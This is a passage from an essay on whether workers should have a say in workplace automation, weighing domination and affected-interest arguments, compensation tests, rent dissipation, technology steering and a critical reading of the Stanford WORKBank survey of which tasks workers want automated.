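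The domination argument is stronger here, because the power to end a job makes it harder for workers to resist an employer's other powers. An adjuster puts up with monitoring partly because she might lose her job if she refused. González-Ricoy opposes dismissal without a reason, and he objects to workers having no say over board decisions to close or relocate plants. Closing a claims office because software can do the work is much the same. However, the argument requires only that decision-makers have to take the staff's interests seriously, and they could do so and still close the office. It supports giving workers a share in the decision, and giving those affected notice and reasons, but not a guarantee that anyone will keep their job.

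A vote among the staff does not protect the people most at risk. Suppose an office has seven adjusters and three intake clerks, and new software would replace the clerks and raise the adjusters' bonuses. The adjusters could outvote the clerks seven to three. González-Ricoy worries about cooperatives in which a majority dismisses a minority to raise its own income, and he wants sector agreements and national law to limit what workers may do to each other.

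Giving the three clerks a veto would reverse the problem, since they could block software that benefits everyone else. In practice, they might accept it in exchange for payment. If the software is worth 300,000 euros to the company and losing their jobs would cost the clerks 180,000 euros between them, any total payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. The veto would then work as a right to bargain for compensation. But if each clerk had a separate veto, any one of them could hold out for most of the gain, so a collective agreement would be more workable.

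### Everyone else who is affected

Another argument for giving workers a say rests on the principle that people should have a voice in decisions that affect their interests. Automation affects workers' interests, often severely, so they should have a voice in it. This argument doesn't depend on whether the employer has authority over them or whether they can leave. It also holds for people whose judgment is poor, because their stake in the decision is what entitles them to a voice.

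Customers and jobseekers also have a stake. Goodin has argued that, taken strictly, the principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, because it is so hard to predict whom a decision might affect. Even a looser version could leave staff outvoted. Suppose software for processing claims would cost four adjusters 50,000 euros each, while 10,000 customers would each gain 25 euros from faster payment. If everyone had an equal vote, the customers would outvote the adjusters by 10,000 to four.

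A natural remedy is to give people more say the more they stand to gain or lose. Each adjuster would then have 2,000 times the weight of a customer, but the adjusters would still lose the vote, because the customers' stakes add up to 250,000 euros and theirs to 200,000. If votes are proportional to stakes and everyone votes selfishly, the side with more at stake in total always wins, which is the compensation test again. Measuring stakes by the harm people suffer rather than in euros would probably help the adjusters, since losing a livelihood is worse than many small delays, but their claim would still be of the same kind as the customers'.

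Democratic theorists offer an alternative to the affected-interests principle, which is that everyone subject to an authority should have a say over it. This singles out staff, because an insurer directs their working day but has no such authority over its customers. It also leaves out jobseekers, who may never get an interview because of the software, so their interests need some other protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests involving clearly defined groups, such as a hospital's patients, in how the organisation is governed, and protecting more diffuse groups through legislation. For automation, the affected-interests principle supports wide consultation, perhaps with some seats for customers, but it can't justify codetermination by workers alone.

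### Practice for citizenship

John Stuart Mill hoped that people who governed themselves on a small scale would learn to do so on a larger one. In the argument he inspired, a democracy needs citizens who can reason about the common good, decide things with equals and resist anyone who tries to take that power away. Full-time workers spend more of their adult lives working than doing anything else except sleeping, and the habits they form at work are likely to carry over into the rest of their lives. If they only carry out other people's plans, they will get little practice in self-government. Society therefore has a reason to involve them in decisions at work.

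The evidence that participation at work encourages participation in politics is mixed. González-Ricoy cites a study of 1,247 workers, in democratic and ordinary companies, that found a much weaker link than the theory's advocates had claimed. Later research described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more favourable. In European data, employees of more democratic companies had more trust in politics and took part in it more. In Germany, works councils increased men's interest in politics but not women's. However, politically active people may seek out democratic employers, and there is some evidence that grievances at work also drive people into politics. The philosopher Orlando Lazar adds in *Trust the System* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that there are too few democratic workplaces to show what would happen if they became common.

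This argument gives society a reason to involve workers, so it supports a worker's own claim less securely than the argument from domination does. The reason would weaken if clubs and local associations turned out to be better training in self-government. The argument also favours direct participation over representation. Adjusters get more practice in governing themselves by meeting to decide which checks to hand over to software than by electing one board member every few years. A veto would give them no further practice unless they discussed how to use it.

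Lazar is concerned with the opposite kind of training, in which people who spend years following instructions from a program that offers no way to object may lose the habit of objecting. A worker in a British supermarket warehouse said people there kept repeating "just trust the system". An employee can at least argue with a human supervisor, and might change the supervisor's mind.

### AI as a way of governing work

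In *Reimagining the future of work* (2026), a podcast from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the sociologist Ferreras calls AI systems "governmental technologies" because firms use them to change how they organise, divide and assign work. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor who spoke with her, had noticed about 15 years earlier that software was replacing the managers who hired, directed and fired gig-economy drivers and couriers, who kept their own work. The practice has since spread. Lazar cites an OECD study in which 90% of US firms and 74% of European firms used software for at least part of a manager's work, though often only for simple tasks such as recording when people arrive.

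Buying a system of this kind is more like adopting new workplace rules than buying faster computers, because it changes how people are governed as well as how they produce. This answers part of the objection from narrow purposes. It also means that the domination argument applies to some decisions about technology even when nobody loses a job.

Capasso's main example is Frank, a program that the delivery company Deliveroo used in Italy to rank its riders by reliability and participation. Frank treated riders who cancelled late because of a strike or an illness the same as those with a trivial reason, and a low ranking could mean less work. A court in Bologna ruled in December 2020 that this was discriminatory. Deliveroo had to compensate the unions that had sued, but Capasso says the algorithm didn't change. She concludes that workers need transparency and a part in decisions before companies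 start using such systems.

She also argues that AI can dominate people without an identifiable dominator, through opaque programs, market pressure and shared ideas of what makes a good employee. This may describe a courier's experience well, but it makes workplace democracy a less complete remedy than she suggests. A works council can refuse a feature of one program but cannot control the prices of a competitor that uses it, so this form of domination also calls for sector agreements and legislation.

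Ferreras and Adams-Prassl, who have advised the Spanish government on workers' participation, propose a "right to shape AI". It would involve workers in choosing systems, supervising them and challenging their results, which amounts to codetermination over how a firm uses AI. Adams-Prassl thinks employers would often benefit. Most firms buy ready-made software and have to fit it to their own processes, and he says German works councils have helped with this while keeping the "creepier features" switched off. Where both sides gain, a sensible employer would involve staff voluntarily, so the right matters most when an employer wants to use the "creepier features".

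Mardosas deals with automation directly. He derives three tests from arguments for workplace democracy other than the comparison with states. The test for recognition draws on the philosopher Axel Honneth, who holds that people need others to value their particular skills and contributions. The test for meaningful work draws on Ruth Yeoman, who thinks workers together give their work meaning by negotiating how to do it.

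| Test | Automation that fails | Automation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A program dictates the tasks and the pace | Workers control the data and use it to make better decisions |
| Recognition | Work breaks down into steps that anyone could do | Machines do the dull tasks, and people use more of their skills |
| Meaningful work | Managers impose machines, and workers have to adjust | Workers decide which machines to introduce and where, and perhaps help design them |

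The Australian claims system from the first section has mixed results on these tests. Handlers keep some autonomy because they make the final decision, but they rely on a program's summary. Automating the routine checks helps with recognition, unless interpreting policies was the skill that colleagues admired. The system passes the last test only if handlers helped choose which checks to automate. An employer who imposed excellent software without consulting them would fail, so this test supports codetermination even where managers would have chosen well.

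Mardosas would resist automation that restricts any of the three, but most software improves some parts of a job and worsens others, and he gives no rule for weighing the gains against the losses. The tests also concern the work that remains, so an office that cut its adjusters from ten to six could pass all three if the six who stayed had more interesting work and had helped plan the change.

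## Productivity, prices and the interests of everyone else

The main economic objection to letting workers refuse automation is that customers, and others outside the workplace, may miss out on the gains from cheaper work. A claims office, for example, could be fully democratic and still charge its customers more than it needs to.

### The case against a veto

When a machine does a job for less money, competition usually forces firms to pass part of the saving on to customers. Acemoglu and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about automation, give the example of diabetics measuring their blood glucose, which used to require an expert and is now cheap and easy. Laboratory staff would have had good reason to veto the home meter if they had been able to, and diabetics would then still need appointments to have their glucose measured.

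The staff might well have got their way. Each customer often gains too little from a machine to attend a meeting about it, while the people whose jobs are at stake have a strong reason to go. Occupational licensing gives some idea of what happens when people can keep out competitors. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more, although they can handle many tasks once limited to doctors. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, research on licensing generally finds less competition, higher prices and at best mixed effects on quality.

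Some of the benefits of automation aren't financial. Brynjolfsson (2022) observes in *The Turing Trap* that dangerous, dull or dirty tasks are often the first that firms automate. Workers who face the danger themselves have a reason to welcome automation, so giving them a veto may do little harm. A veto is more worrying when the danger falls on passengers or patients, who would suffer from a refusal but have no vote on it.

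Customers who save on their insurance also spend the money on other things, which creates work, some of it in new trades. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that more than six in ten workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But the new jobs may go to people other than the displaced workers, and they may come too late. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites evidence that displacement has intensified over four decades while the creation of new work has not always kept pace.

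A veto may not save the jobs it is meant to protect. If workers refuse automation and rivals undercut their company, they may lose their jobs a few years later, when the company can no longer afford severance pay.

### A machine that saves $10 million

Suppose a company with a million customers employs 100 people to do a task that a machine could do. The machine would save $10 million a year, and competition makes the company pass all of it on, so each customer pays $10 less. Each of the 100 workers loses the equivalent of $60,000 a year, or $6 million in total, so the net gain is $4 million.

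The machine passes the compensation test, because the customers could give the workers $6 million and still be $4 million better off. Economists devised the test in the late 1930s because nobody can measure whether a worker's distress outweighs a million small conveniences. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. The test doesn't require that measurement, because full repayment would leave nobody worse off. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, regards the test as one of economic efficiency, so passing it doesn't make a change fair.

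If the company pays the workers $6 million, its prices fall by $4 per customer instead of $10. Everyone is then at least as well off as before, and the workers have no financial reason to object. If it pays nothing, 100 people bear the whole cost of a benefit to a million others. Hicks knew that this was the usual outcome, and wrote that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He didn't think that society always owed them compensation, which he considered a question of distribution with no generally acceptable answer. In a footnote he suggested that, for inventions, the fact that people ought to have allowed for the risk was probably a decisive argument against compensation. But it would have been hard for someone who trained as a claims adjuster in 2005 to foresee that risk.

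A better argument for not compensating the workers is that people can expect to gain from automation in the long run. Suppose the 100 workers are among the million customers. Someone who doesn't know whose jobs will go has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $60,000, an expected loss of $6, and will certainly gain $10. Most people would accept that, and would gain even more from hundreds of such machines. But adjusters know that they are more exposed than plumbers, so they have less reason to agree. And since most people dislike a small risk of a very large loss, they would be better off paying $6 for full insurance and keeping the other $4. The argument therefore favours automation with compensation over automation without it.

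### When the employer gains and society loses

If the machine saves only $5 million, the workers still lose $6 million, so society is $1 million worse off. The employer gains anyway, whether it keeps the $5 million or uses it to undercut its rivals, because the workers' loss doesn't appear in its accounts.

A machine can save a company money and still waste resources. Suppose each worker costs the company $110,000 a year and could earn $50,000 elsewhere, which accounts for the $60,000 loss. The 100 workers cost $11 million, so a machine that costs $6 million saves the company $5 million. But if pay is a fair measure of what the workers would produce in their next jobs, they would produce only about $5 million worth of goods there, so society has spent $6 million on machinery to free $5 million worth of labour. In the first version of the example, the machine cost only $1 million.

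This employer gains from any machine that costs less than $11 million, but society gains only if it costs less than $5 million. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies the cases in between. It defines a rent as the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere, excluding extra pay for scarce skills or unpleasant conditions. Rents can come from union bargaining, from licensing, or from employers who pay more to motivate their staff. A company saves the rent when it automates, but society doesn't, because the rent was only a transfer from the company to the worker. Firms therefore have the most reason to automate the tasks with the highest rents, even where the machine is barely better than the person.

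Nobody can observe rents directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated them for the United States between 1980 and 2016 from pay differences between industries and occupations, the wages displaced workers lost, and how rarely people quit. On average, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere. At that rate, a worker on $110,000 could earn about $81,000 in another job, so the example exaggerates. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60–90% of this, leaving a gain of 0.3–1.3%. The estimates assume that rents don't adjust in response to automation, and they mostly concern robots and ordinary software. They therefore show that wasteful automation can be common, but not how much of today's AI is wasteful.

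An economist could reply that the problem is high wages. The machine saves $50,000 per worker, and each worker would lose $60,000, so a pay cut of $55,000 would leave both sides better off than automating. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge in a footnote that fully efficient bargaining would remove the problem. Such bargaining would prevent waste, but it wouldn't do much to protect the workers, who would keep their jobs at half their former pay. These are separate aims, even when the same decision serves both.

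### Three rules for the same two machines

An employer who ignores workers' losses installs both machines, while a regulator who counts those losses approves only the first. If workers have a veto, the outcome depends on whether they and the employer can agree on a deal.

| Rule | Machine that saves $10 million | Machine that saves $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore workers' losses | Goes ahead; society gains $4 million | Goes ahead; society loses $1 million |
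| Count their losses | Goes ahead; society gains $4 million, but the workers may get nothing | Stopped |
| Veto, no deal possible | Stopped; society forgoes $4 million | Stopped |
| Veto, with a deal | Goes ahead; the workers receive at least $6 million | Stopped |

Counting losses gives the best total, but someone has to know that the losses come to $6 million, and both sides have a reason to misstate the figure.

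If workers refused every machine, whatever they were offered, a veto would be better than ignoring their wishes only if there were more than four wasteful machines for every worthwhile one, because each worthwhile machine is worth $4 million and each wasteful one costs $1 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that American automation still raised productivity slightly overall, so refusing all of it would have been worse for output than ignoring workers' losses. The case for a veto therefore depends on workers accepting payment to let most of the worthwhile machines go ahead.

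### Why the deals fail

As with the intake clerks, a single veto held jointly leaves room for a deal, here at anything between $60,000 and $100,000 per worker. Separate vetoes let each worker hold out for more. Once 99 of them have settled for $60,000 each, $4.06 million of the saving is left, and the last worker can demand nearly all of it, so everyone would like to settle last. But if just twelve of them hold out for $1 million each, the payments would exceed the entire saving, and nobody gets anything.

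Majority voting prevents hold-out, but the majority may settle for $70,000 on behalf of a colleague who would need $150,000 to be as well off as before. An arbitrator could instead set a fair payment for each person and let the employer go ahead after paying it. That also prevents hold-out, but it replaces the workers' veto with a right to compensation.

Deals can fail even with one union and one employer. Suppose the machine saves $7 million, but the union believes it saves $10 million and asks for $8 million. The employer truthfully says it can't pay that much, but an employer whose machine saved $10 million would say the same, so the union may not believe it. Both would have gained from a settlement at $6.5 million. Letting the union's accountants see the figures would help. Workers might also wait until the company has bought the machine before raising their price, and a company that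 expects this may not invest at all. However, the studies of codetermination that González-Ricoy cites found no heavy loss of investment.

The payment that workers would accept also depends on how rich they are. Someone with savings might refuse anything under $90,000, while someone behind with the rent might take $30,000. If all 100 were behind with the rent, their measured loss would be $3 million, and the machine that saves $5 million would pass the compensation test, although losing the job would probably hurt them more than it would hurt people with savings. The result also depends on whether the workers already have a veto. If they do, they could demand the full $6 million, but if they don't, they would have to pay the employer to keep their jobs, and might be able to afford $20,000 each, or $2 million. The efficiency calculation therefore can't determine who should have the veto in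 a close case.

Counting dollars also means treating a dollar as equally important to everyone. Hicks noted that even his predecessors Marshall and Pigou, who tried to add up people's satisfactions, ignored the fact that money matters more to the poor. If a dollar lost by a displaced worker counts for more than about 1.7 times a dollar gained by a customer, the first machine does more harm than good. But workers on $110,000 are better off than many of their customers, so weighting dollars by need could also favour the machine. The size of each worker's loss does favour the workers, because someone could lose a house.

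### Rivals who automate anyway

The company can compensate its workers out of the savings only if it keeps some of that money. If its rivals automate without compensating anyone, competition will force its prices down by the full $10, and it will have nothing left for compensation. One company alone may then be unable to offer a deal that would benefit everyone.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competition can also make firms automate more than is good for their own profits, because displaced workers have less to spend. Suppose, using their illustrative figures, that AI does for $30 a task that a worker did for $100. The employer saves $70. The worker replaces $30 of the lost income and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the employer bears only $3.50 of that loss and the other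 nine bear $31.50. The employer therefore gains $66.50, while the industry as a whole gains $35. In their model, each further task is harder to automate than the last, so firms stop when the added difficulty cancels out the gain. Acting separately, the ten firms automate almost twice as much as they would choose to together.

A firm that chooses not to automate still loses sales when its rivals lay off workers, because those workers spend less, and it gets none of the savings. An agreement among firms to limit automation would be unstable, because each could gain by breaking it and the others couldn't easily check whether it had. A firm's deal with its own workers helps a little, since they spend their severance pay, but most of the sales lost because of its layoffs are lost by other firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would fully solve the problem.

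The basic model rests on narrow assumptions: owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, AI produces no more than the workers did, and no central bank responds when demand falls. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. The model still strengthens the case for sector agreements and national rules over a veto in one company, at least where the company's rivals aren't abroad.

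### Steering technology

Vetoes and payments both deal with machines that have already been invented, but some economists would rather influence which machines get invented. Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots and chanting for the sick. The Greeks would have had all the leisure and pottery they wanted, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services, and Brynjolfsson credits augmentation more than automation for the tenfold rise in median wages since 1820.

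He thinks businesses nonetheless favour automation because labour is usually their largest cost, and because testing a machine on an existing task is easier than rethinking the work. He warns of a "Turing Trap", in which machines become better substitutes for people, and workers lose bargaining power, come to depend on whoever controls the machines, and can no longer improve their position.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) assess whether an innovation is good for workers by looking at whether it complements or replaces labour, how well paid the affected workers are, and how much of the product's cost goes on labour. By this reasoning, a tool that makes care assistants more productive would be a better target than one that does the same for bankers. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology unambiguously pro-worker only if it creates new tasks that need new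 expertise. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first lets untrained people do the work by following instructions, so airlines no longer need to pay for training and skill. The second helps trained mechanics find faults. The third teaches them to maintain spacecraft, a field where demand is growing and few people have jobs to lose.

The second tool shows how steering can conflict with workers' wishes. It would help junior mechanics do work that now goes to senior mechanics, who might reasonably vote against it even though it would benefit the juniors, the airlines and the passengers. Steering is meant to help workers in general, including those looking for a job, but only people who already have jobs would hold a veto.

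Governments can use taxes and research funding to steer automation. The US now taxes equipment and software much less than hiring and training people, and Acemoglu and colleagues would make these taxes equal. They would also direct public research money, which came to almost $3 billion a year for AI between 2022 and 2024, towards tools that work well with people. Some useful tools are simple. A Chinese delivery platform added a program that converted speech to text and text to speech for couriers with impaired hearing, who have to phone customers to get into buildings. Their customer reviews had been worse than other couriers', but the gap closed after the change.

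But a government that pays for a tool can't be sure how employers will use it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology for different purposes, and admit they can't predict which use will prevail. An employer can use a helpful assistant to supervise workers, so workers still need a say at work even if the government steers research. "Worker voice" is one of the nine proposals Acemoglu and colleagues make.

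### Letting automation run and paying for the losses

The alternative is to let firms automate freely and compensate the losers through taxes, insurance or income support. If this were cheap and reliable, it would be hard to improve on, since society would get the full benefit of the machines and nobody would be poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, point out that compensating the losers may be impossible where redistribution costs too much.

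Some taxes also affect which machines firms install. A charge of $60,000 for each displaced worker would turn the employer's $5 million saving from the wasteful machine into a $1 million loss, while the good machine would still leave it $4 million better off. A 30% tax on profits wouldn't stop the employer from installing the wasteful machine, because it would still keep $3.5 million of the saving. A basic income paid from general taxation wouldn't change the calculation either. The charge would have the same effect as counting workers' losses, without giving anyone a veto, and the money could go to the workers. But it would be difficult to set, since losses vary from person to person, and employers who expect to pay it might hire fewer people.

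Compensation can also come too late. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, model displaced workers who take time to find new work and can't borrow much in the meantime. Firms don't consider that automation cuts these workers' incomes just when they most need to borrow. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should slow automation even if it cares only about efficiency, not equality, and they estimate a welfare gain of 4%. The gains remain important even when social insurance is generous. These findings are a better argument for notice periods and gradual introduction than for a veto, which could block the automation of a job permanently.

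Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology is more useful where the safety net works badly. The benefit of steering first rises as technology makes labour less valuable. Past a certain point it falls, and redistribution becomes the better policy, because there is little use in designing tools to raise the value of labour that hardly anyone needs. Steering then focuses increasingly on people's well-being rather than their productivity.

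Whether redistribution could be enough depends partly on why jobs matter. In *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek gives two reasons for providing well-paid jobs instead of transfers. Jobs may give people meaning, or transfers may be too difficult politically. A payment can make up for some of the lost meaning, since people leave jobs they love for better-paid ones, and the $60,000 in the example could include something for lost colleagues and pride. But cheques to displaced workers don't compensate the rest of a town where work has disappeared. Brynjolfsson links fading opportunities to alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse, which also harm people who never worked for the company.

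He also doubts that redistribution would last, because people whom the economy no longer needs would have little power to stop a later government from changing the terms. Adjusters can threaten to strike while insurers need them, but a former adjuster living on a public income has no work to withhold if parliament decides to cut that income.

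## Surveys of what workers want automated

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which of their tasks they wanted automated. The survey covered 844 tasks, and the researchers also asked 52 AI experts how well AI could do them. Other researchers already use the resulting database, WORKBank, to decide what AI agents should learn to do.

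### One task at a time

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and workers do each of them on a computer at least once a month. Most participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and the rest from the freelance marketplace Upwork, LinkedIn and flyers. They first talked aloud about their work and how they imagined using AI, then rated only tasks they had done before.

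For each task, workers first said how worried they would be about being replaced if AI could do it completely, and how much they enjoyed it, leaving pay aside. They then rated their desire for automation by imagining that an AI system could do the whole task and answering "how much do you want it to do it for you?" The options were 1 (not at all), 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately), 4 (a lot) and 5 (entirely). This order makes people think about what they might lose before they answer, so the ratings are probably more considered than those from an ordinary poll.

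The average rating was above 3 out of 5 for 46.1% of the tasks. It was 4 or more for 7.1% of tasks and 2 or less for 6.2%. Tax preparers gave 5 to scheduling appointments, emergency call handlers gave 4.67 to keeping files such as staff rosters, and payroll clerks gave 4.60 to correcting earlier pay errors. Ticket agents gave only 1.50 to tracing lost luggage, and editors gave 1.60 to writing articles.

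Some workers wanted to hand over analysis and keep clerical tasks, the opposite of what an outsider might expect. Logistics analysts rated automating the application of analytic methods, which sounds like the skilled core of their job, at 4.33, but gave only 1.50 to automating contact with suppliers to ask what they have in stock. Librarians wanted to keep cataloguing (1.67).

Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant, and their average rating was above 3 for only 17.1% of their tasks. They objected mainly to AI doing the creative part. One art director welcomed help with the repetitive and tedious steps but added, "No content creation."

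Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs (−0.22). Both links are weak, with enjoyment associated with about 8% of the variation in desire for automation and fear with about 5%. The true links may be stronger, because each average is based on only a few people's answers, and the resulting noise weakens the measured correlations. Even so, the typical worker probably isn't holding on to tedious tasks only to protect their job.

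People have misreported these figures in ways that change their meaning. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave 46.1% of tasks as 46.1% of workers, but the two differ because nearly every worker could have at least one task to hand over. Stanford University's *What workers really want from AI* reported that 45% of workers doubted AI's reliability and 23% feared losing their jobs. Those percentages cover only the 28% who voiced any concern when describing how they might use AI, so they amount to about 13% and 6% of participants. Nobody had asked participants directly about their fears at that point, and more would presumably have mentioned job loss if asked.

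### The Human Agency Scale

Workers may want help with a task without wanting it fully automated. Shao and colleagues therefore devised the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement.

| Level | What the human contributes | A possible example in a claims office |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Nothing; AI does the task alone | Software extends a rental-car booking |
| H2 | Minimal input | An adjuster glances over standard letters that software has written |
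| H3 | An equal share, with better results than either could get alone | An adjuster and software work out the cost of a house fire together |
| H4 | Input that AI needs to finish the task | Software assembles a fraud file, but an adjuster has to question the witnesses |
| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which AI can't function | An adjuster negotiates with a bereaved family while software takes notes |

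H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower one on the remaining quarter. On 16.4% of tasks, they chose two levels above the experts, according to the project website of Shao and colleagues. Financial examiners, who check that banks obey the rules, mostly chose H4 where the experts mostly chose H1. By contrast, aerospace engineers chose H3 where the experts thought continuous human involvement essential.

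Shao and colleagues interpret these answers as the level of involvement workers desire, and expect friction as AI improves. But workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A financial examiner who chose H4 may have wanted to stay involved, or may have thought that the software would miss things. In the second case, the examiner and the experts disagree about a fact, and a trial could show who is right, but it could not refute a wish to stay involved. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which uses WORKBank to estimate workers' welfare, overlooks this difference and describes the scale as measuring how much involvement workers would like to keep.

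The experts' judgments aren't fully reliable either. The experts were mostly doctoral students, academics and engineers who worked on AI. They knew what the software could do, but few can have known what a financial examiner's daily work involves. Their agreement with each other was moderate, at a little over 0.5 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Four zones

Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones by combining the workers' automation desire with the experts' ratings of AI's capability.

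| Zone | Desire | Capability | Share of tasks | What Shao and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | High | High | 43.1% | Good candidates for automation now |
| Red light | Low | High | 31.6% | Caution, because workers may resist and society may suffer |
| R&D opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% | A promising direction for research |
| Low priority | Low | Low | 12.6% | Not urgent |

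Workers' desire to have a task automated is only weakly correlated (0.17) with AI's ability to do it, so AI is hardly any better at the tasks workers want to give up than at the ones they want to keep. If developers automated only what was easiest, they would take over a good deal of work that people like.

To see what developers are building, Shao and colleagues looked at the 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, an American investor in startups. They used a language model to match each company to the WORKBank tasks its product was meant for. They found what they call a critical mismatch, with 41.0% of the matches falling in the red-light and low-priority zones, where workers don't much want automation.

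However, those two zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so companies choosing tasks at random would have landed there slightly more often than the real ones did. The finding therefore shows that founders take hardly any notice of what workers want, which is bad enough, but it isn't evidence that they prefer to build what workers dislike. It also counts matches between companies and tasks rather than money, and one company can match many tasks. Academic researchers did better, because their papers on AI agents were more concentrated in the R&D opportunity zone, although mostly on tasks in computing, the field the researchers know best.

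### From a zone to a decision

A policy of automating the green tasks, leaving the red ones alone and funding research on the rest would give a lot of weight to the number 3, which is the middle of the scale but isn't neutral. Someone who answers 3 wants AI to take over the task "moderately", and even a 2 expresses a slight wish for it. Workers would want automation for 93.8% of tasks if any average above 2 counted as wanting it, but for only 7.1% if the average had to be 4 or more. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* uses a cut-off of 3.5. The zones seem to use a lower cut-off than the headline figure, since 55.8% of tasks are in the two high-desire zones but only 46.1% have averages above 3.

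The scale also has no options for opposing automation, so a worker who doesn't care either way and one who would strike to keep the task both have to answer "not at all". The difference between these workers is probably the one that matters most to an employer.

Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose ten adjusters rate invoice checking. The average is 3 whether all ten answer 3 or five answer 1 and five answer 5. A cautious trial would suit everybody in the first case. In the second, automating the task would please half the adjusters and upset the other half, so it would be sensible to let each adjuster choose, if the work allows it.

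Shao and colleagues found that, after adjusting for workers' age, income, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how much workers wanted tasks automated. The other 95% was chance and disagreement between people rating the same task. Because each task also had at most about eight ratings on average, the position of any single task is uncertain. Chance differences in who answered typically move a task's average by about 0.4 points, while the real differences between tasks are typically about 0.26 points. A task that scored 3.2 could easily have scored 2.8 with eight other people, which would have put it in a different zone.

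Shao and colleagues tried to address this worry by repeating the analysis on 238 tasks where the raters agreed most and the average was furthest from the overall mean. Differences between tasks then accounted for about 40% of the variation, but choosing tasks this way is bound to raise that figure. The shares of tasks in the four zones hardly changed, which is more reassuring. The overall pattern may well be right even though many individual tasks are in the wrong zone, and the results for a whole sector, such as the arts, are more reliable than those for a single task, such as the one involving ticket agents and luggage. An employer can ask its own staff, so it doesn't need the national average.

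Workers also had to answer without knowing what would happen to them after automation. The question assumes a working system but doesn't mention severance pay, retraining or who benefits from the hours saved. The reason supporters chose most often was that automation would free time for more valuable work (69.4% of the answers of 3 or more), which is a hope about what the employer will do. Workers who were told that the company would cut jobs instead might well have answered differently.

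The same gap affects research that builds on WORKBank. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 130 assignments in 35 occupations, all based on duties for which workers' average desire for automation was above 3. For instance, an agent acting as a reporter's assistant has to check facts across several years of water-quality data. Li and colleagues hope to steer developers from replacing people to helping them. Choosing tasks that people want to give up is a better start than choosing them purely by their value to the employer. But a newspaper that no longer needs reporters to check facts may also need fewer reporters. The test can't prevent that, and Li and colleagues ranked the occupations partly by total wages, which an employer looking for savings would also consider.

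### Lost luggage

The zones depend on what AI could do in early 2025, and it has improved a lot since. On *JobBench*, Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in the month the Stanford survey ended, scored 18.4%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested, scored 45.9% with the same supporting software. The scoring is strict, as an agent gets no credit for a correct fact reached by faulty reasoning. Both models scored highest in the arts and media, at 33.6% and 64.2%. The assignments there are ones that workers do want to delegate, but nothing suggests that AI will improve only at such tasks.

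Ticket agents, for example, rated automating the tracing of lost luggage at 1.50. If the experts rated AI's capability at this task at 2 out of 5 in early 2025, the task fell in the "low priority" zone. Developers would then have had little reason to build the software, so the agents would have kept the task and nobody would have had to decide whether their wishes should count.

Now suppose that by late 2026 an AI agent can search the airlines' databases, contact the airports and arrange the delivery, so its capability is 4.5. The task would then move to the "red light" zone. The human agents would feel as they did before, but following the advice to be cautious would now mean giving up savings that the airline couldn't have made before the software existed.

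The same thing happens to every other task as AI improves. Tasks that workers want to give up move from "R&D opportunity" to "green light", and tasks they want to keep move from "low priority" to "red light". If AI could do all 844 tasks, workers' desire for automation alone would sort them into two zones, with 55.8% in green and 44.2% in red. A rating designed to guide research would then determine whether firms may use working software for more than two-fifths of the tasks.

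The survey isn't fit for that. It didn't include passengers, and someone stranded without a suitcase might care a lot about getting it back in an hour instead of two days. The ratings don't show how much the agents would lose, so nobody could use them to apply the compensation test. They also don't show whether the agents are reluctant because they like the work, distrust the software or fear for their jobs.

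Workers' wishes can also go out of date, as the capability ratings have. Mathematicians in the Stanford survey called AI useless for their work, but few of them would say so at the end of 2026. Stanford University reports that the researchers consider continual updating essential. Before the airline treats luggage tracing as a red light, it should show its agents the working system and ask them again.

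### Pointless tasks and enjoyable ones

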